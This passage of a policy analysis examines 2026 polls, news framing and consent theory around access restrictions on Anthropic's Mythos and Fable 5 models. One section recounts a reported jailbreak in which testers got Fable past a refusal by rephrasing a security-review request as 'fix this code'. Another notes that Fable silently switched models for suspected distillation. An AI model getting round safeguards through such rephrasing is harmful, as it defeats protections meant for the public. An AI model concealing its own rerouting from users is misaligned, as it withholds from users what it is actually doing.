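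Another possible explanation is that the two disputes were about different things. Many people think a factory owner may refuse to make weapons but must obey a safety inspector. They would have sided with Anthropic in March and the government in June without favoring limits in general. The polls cannot show which explanation is right, because the subject, the wording and the side that wanted the limit all changed between March and June.

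A better test would describe one dispute over one model and randomly vary who wants to restrict it. Half the respondents would read that the company wants to restrict the model while officials demand a wide release, and the other half would read the reverse. If most people backed the government in both versions, or the company in both, the idea that they favour whoever wants the limit would be wrong. That idea would also be less plausible if support for the limit disappeared when the model had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance.

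### Eight ways of asking about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions in a poll of 1,007 likely voters. The range gives some idea of how much a question's wording can change the answer. The poll finished the day before the directive reached Anthropic.

| What people chose between | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure |
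|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safeguards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review before release, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% | about 16% |
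| Support or oppose a formal safety review | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Support or oppose government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

The institute attributes the range to framing, but the questions also described different policies. Someone could reasonably want mandatory safeguards and still have doubts about letting government experts test private models. Two of the questions covered nearly the same policy, a formal review before release. Support was 65% when people read that critics feared red tape and slower innovation, and 68% when the question mentioned drug approval and the alternative was to rely mostly on companies' own tests. That difference is smaller than the poll's 4.2-point margin of error, so the wording hardly mattered in this case.

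The alternative people were offered mattered much more. The first five questions in the table are forced choices, which ask people to pick between two policies instead of approving or rejecting one. The poll also used this format to ask about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory safeguards. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI-specific rules to data centres with safeguards.

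A person can choose a ban over no rules and reject it in favor of safeguards without being confused, because they may like safeguards best, a ban second and no rules least. An access restriction could likewise win or lose a majority depending on the alternative. It would probably do well against releasing a dangerous model with no precautions, and worse against releasing the same model with better safeguards.

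Forced choices are useful because they make people face a trade-off, but the pollster still has to describe both sides fairly. The AI Policy Institute says that its forced choices mostly paired each option with its strongest objection, but the question that produced the 78% did not. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. People read that safeguards would help prevent bioweapons and stop AI evading human control, but nothing about possible drawbacks.

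The question on formal review comes closest to access restrictions. Pollsters warned respondents that officials might get "too much control over which AI products reach the public", and 65% still supported the review. Pollsters also told them that White House officials were considering an executive order on the subject, although Trump had signed one eight days before the poll began. Unless the pollsters meant a further order, the question was already out of date. The order Trump signed made review voluntary, which only 22% of respondents preferred to required review.

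In another question, 64% supported export controls on AI for China, Russia and "other adversary nations". The directive that came the day after the poll closed also applied to people from allied countries. Someone who wants to keep AI from the Russian government may not support a rule that also keeps it from a Canadian engineer.

The most popular measure was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, which 86% of respondents agreed there should be. The pollsters did not say how it would work or who would control it. According to the institute's own report, control over a model can include revoking access through an API or restricting what the model can do, and Anthropic's shutdown of Fable was a particularly blunt example. But agreeing that there should be an off switch doesn't necessarily mean supporting that shutdown, since many respondents probably pictured a machine that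 was out of control.

### Who answers, and who pays

The institute recruited its voters through opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys online, usually for a small reward. Some polling organisations use probability panels instead. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, picks US households at random from a list that covers about 97% of them, then contacts people by post, phone, email and in person, according to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026). Because NORC knows each household's chance of selection, it can estimate how far the sample is likely to differ from the country. People can't volunteer for the panel, though some of those invited refuse to join.

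Pollsters try to correct an opt-in sample by weighting it, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences the pollster has not measured, and enthusiasm for technology is likely to be one of them. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, recruited 2,002 British adults online and matched them to the population by age, gender and region. Almost 93% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The same paper cites an Ipsos study for the BBC that put the national figure at 58%. The two surveys may have defined use differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points. Respondents in a sample with so many chatbot users might care more than the general public about losing access to chatbots.

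Opt-in polls have some value. The AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. This is only partly reassuring, because YouGov also relies on an online panel of volunteers. Verasight mixes methods, recruiting some members by random selection of addresses and phone numbers and others through online advertising. Both organisations publish margins of error that assume random sampling, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

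The sponsor of a poll can influence its results too, even when it reports the data honestly, mostly by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. ITIF took its headline about tech companies from a poll whose most lopsided results were on a different subject, with 79% saying that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. The AI Policy Institute called its report *The AI Safety Majority*, but it could have led just as accurately with the finding that most voters reject a ban if they can have safeguards instead. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the subject, has also started surveying the general public.

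Even so, polls with different samples, sponsors and methods all find that most Americans want some kind of oversight. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), for example, reports on a poll of 1,002 registered voters, chosen at random from a national list and reached mostly by phone. A Republican polling firm and a Democratic one ran it together, and 80% of respondents wanted regulation to put the public interest ahead of innovation. The disagreement starts when the questions become more specific.

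### Opinions formed on the spot

People often answer questions they have never thought about. The political scientist Philip Converse made this problem famous in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He compared answers the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people switched sides from one interview to the next, though there was no sign that public opinion as a whole had shifted. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and that the rest were answering more or less at random, giving what he called non-attitudes.

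Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that Converse had judged the public too harshly. He put part of the blame on pollsters, because someone with a settled view may interpret a vague question differently each time and so appear to change their mind. The disagreement is relevant to polls about AI, which often use terms like "risk", "safety" and "the most powerful systems" without defining them.

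Researchers have also tested the problem directly by asking about things that do not exist. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such act existed, but about a third of the respondents gave an opinion. Far fewer gave one when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. The answers were probably not entirely random, because a person who has never heard of an act may guess what it is and answer from a general feeling about government.

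Something similar may have happened in the June survey about Fable. A person who knew nothing about the model could still sincerely support blocking dangerous products without having an opinion about Fable itself. When the pollsters asked about the actual dispute and offered people an easy way to say they had no view, 56% took it, compared with 35% who were unsure about disputes in general. Part of that increase may come from the phrasing, since "I'm not familiar enough with the situation" is less embarrassing to tick than "I'm not sure". ITIF's poll found a similar lack of familiarity in February, when 56% had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon dispute and only 12% had heard a lot.

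A "not sure" option does not always change the main result. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow, and 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults had no comparable "not sure" group, and nearly everyone answered. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought development was too quick and 8% too slow, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 27% for about right. If people without a view had to choose an answer in September, they seem to have chosen "about right" or "too slow", and the share who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed.

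Opinion held steady even though, between February and September, the public learned about Mythos, the government withdrew access to Fable and then restored it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found a higher share, 71%, saying that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), but the difference could come from the sample or wording. These polls suggest that most Americans had made up their minds about the pace of AI before the restrictions began. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in September, found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These results don't show what they think about access. A person who wants slower development might welcome a vetted release, or might object that the company is still building the model and only the public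 has to wait.

Pollsters can get more considered answers by explaining the subject first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) opened a questionnaire on AI by describing how programs went from following fixed instructions to learning from examples, and where people now use them. Such an explanation helps people who have never thought about the topic, but it also gives its writer a lot of influence over their answers.

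Pollsters can also interview the same people again, as Converse did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 of whom it had already interviewed in February and March. A panel like this could show whether individuals gave the same answers before and after the Fable episode, which national totals cannot show because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out.

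### Which government?

In Verasight's survey, 49% wanted "the government" to have the final say over safety disputes. In 2026 that meant the president, the commerce secretary and a few other officials. Americans are much less supportive when pollsters name the president specifically. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports on a December 2025 poll that asked registered voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry was chosen by 28%, state governments by 26%, Congress by 24% and the president by only 11%.

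Voters in that poll apparently had to choose a single overseer, so none came close to a majority. In May 2026, Fox asked how much responsibility each possible overseer should have, and 54% said a great deal for the technology industry, 51% for the federal government and 39% for state governments. Many people evidently want both companies and government involved, which a question that allows only one choice cannot show.

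Respondents also doubted that the government would do the job well. In a CBS News poll in May, 67% said that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people used AI appropriately. Democrats and independents mostly shared this view, while Republicans were divided (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). In September, AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Only 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% thought that neither party would do a good job.

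These results are consistent with the 49%, because people can want the government to have the final say and still think the current one will use it badly. But confidence in government as a regulator partly depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government can regulate AI effectively. A Democratic president might well reverse the pattern again, and support for a blocking power could then shift between the parties even if the rules stayed the same.

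Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In the June survey, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. CBS found that 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. A vetted-access scheme gives a company more power, at least over who gets its best model, so people may be suspicious of one even if they accept the safety argument.

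ITIF's poll asked whom people trusted on AI decisions. An independent scientific or ethics review board was the most trusted option at 22%, followed by the military and AI companies at 14% each. A quarter of respondents were not sure.

### Outside the United States

The June directive explicitly cut off foreign nationals, so American polls leave out the people it was aimed at. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment at least shows that preferences about who should regulate AI vary between countries. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States were more likely to choose a proposal that put government in charge than one that left firms to regulate themselves. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference.

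The preference for safety over innovation was more widespread. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international ones. None of these questions was about a foreign government deciding whether people could use a model, so Britons who want international rules would not necessarily accept an American directive.

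In Enock and Margetts's British survey, 77% of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so many must have been both. The researchers did not ask about oversight or access. Their sample used chatbots heavily, so enthusiasm may be lower in the country as a whole.

### A question about vetted access

None of the poll questions described so far asks whether approved organisations should be able to use a model that no one else can. The AI Policy Institute's report mentions Mythos only as background. None of the 17 questions in the June survey was about Anthropic's list of partners or how an organisation could join it.

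The closest question predates all of the 2026 restrictions. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted in March and April 2025 for RAND, a research organisation. The paper considers who should be allowed to run the most capable models and cites proposals to limit this to vetted operators. Most respondents supported oversight in principle. On a ten-point scale of how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a score of six or higher and 48% gave a ten. The wording may have raised these scores by suggesting that "a responsible entity" would do the overseeing.

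The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, no oversight, or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of the people who chose an institution picked one of the two partnerships.

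Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is plausible for some respondents, but the answer literally means that they trusted nobody on the list. Someone with no opinion might accept a vetting scheme after hearing the case for it, while someone who distrusts every institution listed might oppose it whoever was in charge. A separate "don't know" option would have distinguished the two groups.

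How much people cared about monitoring was also related to whom they trusted. With factors such as age, income and sex held constant, each extra point on the importance scale was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. These correlations come from 2025 answers, so they cannot show how the same people would have reacted to Project Glasswing a year later. But they suggest that somebody who is very worried about advanced AI may still dislike a scheme in which the developer picks the users.

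Even this question is about who runs a model, but most people affected by vetted access only want to use one. A poll on vetted access would have to tell respondents that they would probably be left out and who would choose the approved organisations. It would also need to offer a realistic alternative, such as a later release for everyone or a public version with stronger safeguards. The data-centre results suggest that the choice of alternative alone could shift the results by 19 points.

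## How do news coverage and official statements shape acceptance?

The government sent its June order on Fable 5 to Anthropic in a letter, so most other people who knew about it must have learned of it from the news, or from the company and officials arguing about it. Four ideas from research, mostly on elections and wars, help explain how these sources could affect what people accept.

### Four ideas from the study of news

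Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage influences which issues people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) named it in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. Before the 1968 presidential election, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They also measured how much coverage each issue got in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The correlation between the two was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match.

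That figure is striking, but the study was small, and editors might have been following voters' concerns instead of shaping them. In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested this by showing people recordings of the evening news for a week and adding stories to some of them. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more important problem. But people can think a problem is important without approving of a particular solution. A week of stories about Mythos could convince someone that AI hacking is serious without giving them a view about who should get the model.

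Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) drew on scattered research to define framing as picking out some aspects of an event and making them prominent in a story, so as to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do about it. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the certain result was "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. Another group read that 400 people would die, which is the same result, and only 22% chose it.

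Differences that large are unlikely in a real dispute, because people usually hear more than one description. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) later found that when people hear competing frames, the strength of an argument matters more than how often they hear it.

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Lance Bennett suggested that journalists "index" the range of views in their stories to the range of views among officials. He studied New York Times coverage of US funding for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua in the 1980s. The newspaper carried plenty of opposition while Congress was resisting the president and much less once Congress gave way, although polls still showed that most of the public opposed the funding. The study covered only one newspaper and one issue, but if the theory holds more widely, an objection that no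 official shares will get little coverage, even if many people hold it.

The fourth idea concerns cues, the signals people take from politicians they like or dislike. John Zaller (1992) argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* that people seldom work out a position from scratch. They pick up arguments from political leaders, resist those they recognise as coming from the other side, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind first. People need to follow politics to recognise the other side's arguments, so the best-informed citizens split the most when leaders disagree. Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. While leaders of both parties supported the war, well-informed liberals and conservatives were both especially likely to support it. Once the leaders divided, well-informed liberals turned against it, but well-informed conservatives mostly did not.

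### A phrase from 2019

Journalists were calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" well before Mythos. OpenAI announced the model, which could continue a piece of text from a short prompt, on 14 February 2019. It was crude by current standards, producing reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics and sometimes writing about fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news articles and spam. It published a much smaller version instead.

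In its post announcing GPT-2, OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model. The post did not describe GPT-2 as too dangerous to release.

Headlines about OpenAI's GPT-2 were less tentative than the articles beneath them. TechRadar's headline was *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, but its article said only that the system "could be dangerous in the wrong hands". The Next Web complained that most of the reporting was quite deep but the headlines weren't, and that the public probably now believed something untrue. It also blamed OpenAI, which had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so that the stories all came out on the same day. The briefing combined news about one model with worries about text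 generators in general. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they hadn't known GPT-2 to be dangerous but couldn't completely rule it out.

The embargo let OpenAI influence the agenda by choosing the day the press would discuss its model, but the company couldn't control what the press said. It had hoped for a debate about how researchers should publish risky work, but the debate that followed was about whether the coverage was hysterical.

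In May 2019, OpenAI moved to what it called staged release for GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse after each. The first version had been 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" so far. The security company Sophos (2019) reported this in an article that still introduced GPT-2 as a model its creators had initially deemed too dangerous to release, wording that came from headline writers' paraphrase.

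The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to delay releasing GPT-2. The model may have been harmless, or the delay may have helped, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat.

### The phrase returns

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark were among the people who wrote the GPT-2 post. Both later helped found Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, that a large increase in capabilities had led the company "not to make it generally available". Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

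The report also included measured statements that rarely reached a headline. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low" and noted in a footnote that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. In a passage of the Project Glasswing announcement that Simon Willison, an independent software developer, quoted on his blog, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy models of that class "at scale", but it would need better safeguards first.

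Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that the company "says Mythos is too dangerous to release publicly", and named GPT-2 as the last such case. Nolan used nearly the same words in June. This summary is much fairer to Anthropic than it was to OpenAI, since Anthropic did treat a particular model as too risky for general use. Anthropic had also warned on its website that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

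However, the phrase "too dangerous to release" leaves out a condition. Anthropic thought Mythos was too risky to release with the safeguards it had in April, so people who knew its reasoning would have expected a public version once the safeguards improved. Anyone who had seen only the short phrase would have been surprised when Fable 5 came out two months later, and might reasonably have wondered whether the danger had ever been real. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the critic Gary Marcus wrote sarcastically that Mythos was suddenly "no longer too dangerous to release" after Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on".

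After the June shutdown, Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* said that Anthropic had called Fable "too powerful to release", quoting the phrase without giving a source. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic released Fable after saying it couldn't be released. The article also tied Project Glasswing to Fable's launch, but the project had begun two months earlier with Mythos Preview.

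### Caution, publicity or a shortage of computers

Marcus suspects that the warnings were good for business. He points out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after them, and that the company released the model just as its customers were starting to limit their spending on AI. Nolan reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before Fable's launch. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the April announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else". He thinks many people in the field, including security vendors and the executives who buy from them, had reason to stress the worst case.

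Another suspicion is that Anthropic limited access because it did not have enough computers. Serving a model to millions of people is expensive, and a company short of capacity might prefer to call its limit a precaution. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that this accusation had grown louder by May, when the reliability of Anthropic's services had become a talking point in the industry. Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. Fable's launch price was twice that of the company's next most advanced model, which is consistent with high running costs, though a company can also charge more because its product is better.

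There is independent evidence that the danger was real. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos before the announcement and found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. No model could do those tasks before April 2025. But the institute's test systems had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, but still called Mythos "a big deal". Willison thought that the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

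Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to people who call these announcements scaremongering for marketing purposes, but it also says that Fable made rival models "feel small and dumb". This is one writer's impression of ordinary use, so it is little evidence about hacking, but it counts against the idea that Anthropic was exaggerating a mediocre model.

A company can have a sincere reason for a restriction and also profit from announcing it, so evidence of one motive doesn't rule out the other. The capacity explanation is easier to test in principle, because Anthropic's records would show whether it was short of computers in April. The timing of Fable's release is weak evidence either way, because two months was long enough to improve the safeguards, as Anthropic says it did, and perhaps also to find more capacity. People outside the company have to judge its motives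 largely by its reputation, which probably affects whether they see a restriction as a sacrifice or an advertisement.

### One directive, several stories

In June, Anthropic and the government no longer agreed about the danger, and the public got competing accounts of the same event. Anthropic published its statement on the Friday evening. David Sacks, the White House adviser, posted his version on X the next day, and the Tom's Hardware article *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reported it at length. IBTimes UK and Market Realist used the word "banned" in their headlines. The table shows what a reader of only one of these accounts would probably have believed.

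| What the person read | Who acted? | Whom did the order cover? | How strong was the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement | The government, which left the company no practical choice | Foreign nationals, with the result that everyone lost access | Weak: a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws |
| Sacks's account | The government, reluctantly, after Amodei refused to act | Unclear, since Sacks mostly discussed why the order was necessary | Strong: a trusted partner had got past the guardrails |
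| A "banned" headline | The government | Everyone | Unstated, though a ban suggests that officials had found something serious |

Anthropic's statement accurately describes whom the order covered, though its title mentions only a directive "to suspend access". The statement is less clear about the evidence. Anthropic said the government had given it "only" verbal evidence, but in the same paragraph said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive. Both can be true if the report came from someone else, but a reader who remembered only the word "verbal" would have thought there was no written evidence.

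Sacks began with the caveat that he had spoken to people inside and outside government and was giving "what I believe to be true". The Tom's Hardware headline dropped the caveat and stated as a fact that the government had warned Anthropic. It also said that Anthropic had defended itself by saying that the jailbreak "isn't serious". The quoted words come from Sacks's summary of Anthropic's statement, so the headline presented an opponent's paraphrase as a quotation from the company. The statement itself didn't use those words and called the jailbreak "narrow" and its findings "minor".

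The same headline ended by saying a Chinese group had reportedly accessed the "model". Readers would naturally take this to mean Fable, the only model the headline named. The article explains that the suspicion was about Mythos and came from Semafor, which cited one unnamed person. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the jailbreak.

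*Anthropic Refused To Patch Claude Fable's Jailbreak, So The US Banned It* was more careful about its source, since the full headline ends with "David Sacks Says", although readers saw this attribution only after the accusation.

The "banned" headlines are defensible because Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality, so the order had much the same effect as a ban. Market Realist was also answering a question it said users were already asking: "why was Fable 5 banned?" Montti (2026), in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*, likewise attributed the shutdown to the order. IBTimes UK used "Banned Worldwide" in its headline but explained that Anthropic "made the call" to shut the models down entirely. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm whose clients needed to know exactly what the government had ordered, said in *AI Company Anthropic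 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that Anthropic had suspended access.

The difference matters for judging acceptance because people who were angry about a worldwide ban were objecting to something the government had not ordered. Those who approved of the ban might have felt differently about a rule that applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Details of the jailbreak would have helped readers more than either side's adjectives. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which security expert Katie Moussouris described the report on it. When the testers gave Fable deliberately insecure code and asked it to review the code for security issues, it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code", it did, and they then carried out some further steps by hand. Moussouris, who said that Anthropic was not paying her, called this "the model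 working as intended" for defence. Sacks could reply that a safeguard offers little protection if it fails when the user rephrases a request. They disagree more about how to describe the test than about what happened in it, which is the kind of disagreement Entman had in mind.

Politicians in Europe instead framed the event as a problem of dependence on the United States, which countries could solve by having their own models. IBTimes UK reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said that sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons". Their argument hardly depended on whether the jailbreak was serious, because a well-founded American order would have cut off a British hospital just as quickly.

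### Who gets quoted

Sacks and Anthropic had an advantage over everyone else in this story because they knew things that reporters needed. Companies had a similar advantage in AI news long before governments began to intervene. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles about AI published by six British news outlets over eight months of that year. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government.

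Those figures predate ChatGPT. Government officials surely appear more often now, at least in stories about restrictions, but it's less likely that ordinary users do. In their reports on the Fable dispute, IBTimes UK, Tom's Hardware and Market Realist relied on the company, officials, politicians, an Amazon spokesperson and unnamed insiders. None quoted a person who had lost access. The closest was Al Carns, a British MP, who pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model. Three articles are far too few to establish a pattern, but their choice of sources is what Bennett's theory would predict.

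In the comments under the Tom's Hardware article, several readers mocked the government's reasoning, and one guessed that Anthropic was glad to withdraw a model that cost too much to run. People who comment on a hardware site don't represent the public, but their comments show that some people objected, which the article itself didn't mention.

Secrecy makes reporters more dependent on insiders. Moussouris could challenge the government's account because she knew what was in the report, but few outsiders did. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so reporters had no public dispute between the company and officials to cover. They could still quote Lori Trahan, the congresswoman who objected to the lack of any law or process. According to Bennett's theory, criticism from an elected politician is more likely to reach the news than the same criticism from a user.

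### What a politician's name does

Most of this evidence shows what people could have read, but little about how it affected them. To measure an effect, researchers have to show different people different versions. Verasight did this in its June survey, which asked about a proposal by Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. It randomly assigned people to a question that named Sanders or one that didn't.

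| | Support without Sanders's name | Support with his name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 69% | 64% | −5 points |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% | −11 points |

Respondents were randomly assigned to see the name or not, so the name is the most likely cause of any real difference. Verasight reports a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample, but each version went to only part of it. If the sample was split evenly, the margin on the difference between the two groups would be about 5 points, so chance could barely explain the overall drop. For Republicans, the margin would be roughly 8 to 10 points, depending on how many were in the sample, so their 11-point drop is more convincing.

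Without Sanders's name, support was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans. For these to average 69%, about half the sample would have to be Republican, unless it also included people outside the three groups whose support was much lower. Verasight may have counted independents who lean Republican as Republicans. If so, Republicans alone could account for nearly all of the overall drop.

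The result fits Zaller's theory, since Republicans became less favourable when they learned the idea came from an opponent, though nearly half still supported it. Zaller would also expect the opponent's name to have the most effect on Republicans who follow politics closely, but the published figures aren't broken down in a way that could test this.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested framing in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of present-day harms or as a benefit. They found that the catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they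 had read. The results did not support the worry of some critics of the AI industry that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from problems such as biased software.

If that result carries over to Mythos, headlines about a model "too dangerous to release" probably made some readers more worried about AI. Neither experiment tested whether such headlines also make readers more willing to accept a restriction. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and Verasight's experiment was about who owns AI companies. The polls on the pace of AI are another reason for caution, because the share of Americans who thought it was too fast was almost the same in September as in February, despite months of alarming news.

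Applying the Sanders result to access restrictions also takes some guesswork. In June, Democrats were more likely to trust "the US Government" than Anthropic on the safety of AI models. If the question had used "the Trump administration" instead, their answers might have shifted as Republicans' answers did when they saw Sanders's name. Republicans might have shifted the other way, which could have left the national total about the same.

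### From "likely voters" to "Americans"

Polls also make news, and people tend to simplify the results as they repeat them. The AI Policy Institute's June poll questioned likely voters from opt-in panels. A report on the poll understandably shortened this to "Americans", but likely voters are on average older and more interested in politics than nonvoters. They also don't include foreign nationals living in the United States, whom the Fable directive named but who can't vote in federal elections.

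Pollsters simplify their own results as well. Under the heading "Almost 90% of Americans support the regulation of AI technology", Verasight reported that 89% agreed companies should have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and that 89% agreed independent third parties should have to review those systems. Neither question was about restricting access to a model. A politician who read only the heading could cite it in favour of a restriction, even though a company can publish its test results and still let everybody use the model.

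## Does approval in polls amount to consent?

A politician who wants to defend an access restriction could point to the polls and say that Americans have agreed to it. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about what people must do to count as having consented. Most of them were asking why people have to obey a government at all, but their answers also apply to a government or company that decides who may use an AI model.

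In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the political philosopher Simmons defined consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. He treated consent as something people do, unlike approval, which is an attitude they have. A woman may think it would be a good idea for her brother to borrow her car and still not have lent it to him, and her opinion doesn't excuse him if he takes it. If she does lend it to him, regretting it the next day doesn't change the fact that she consented.

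Polls measure people's attitudes toward restricting access to advanced AI models. At most, they could show that people would have consented if asked, and only if the questions described the actual restriction. Simmons counted such hypothetical consent among the things that resemble consent but are not consent.

### What a "yes" in a poll leaves out

*Consent by Residence* (Puryear, 2019) states that consent theorists generally agree that people must know they are consenting and roughly what they are consenting to. The respondents in the 2026 polls had no reason to think their answers would give anyone permission to do anything. Many also knew little about the restrictions, since more than half of those asked in June were not familiar enough with the Fable dispute to take a side.

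When Fable 5 came out, it passed risky requests to an older model and told the user, except in cases of suspected distillation, when it switched models without an alert. Anthropic apologised after researchers objected, and made the switch visible two days after the launch, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Until then, users could not tell whether the restriction had affected them, so the fact that they kept using Fable was poor evidence that they accepted it.

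Puryear argues for a weaker condition, that people either knew or should have known. Defenders of the limit on Mythos Preview can argue that people should have known about it because the news covered it widely, though it seems harsh to call people negligent for not following product launches. The condition doesn't help defenders of the White House framework, because the public had no chance to read it.

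Consent also requires the ability to refuse. About a fifth of the respondents in June opposed letting officials block risky systems, but the directive on Fable applied regardless. It would still have applied if those who said yes had said no.

The last condition is that consent must be to something specific. A patient who agrees to an operation on her knee hasn't agreed to one on her hip, even if she generally favours surgery. Likewise, a general wish for "regulation" isn't consent to the order on Fable.

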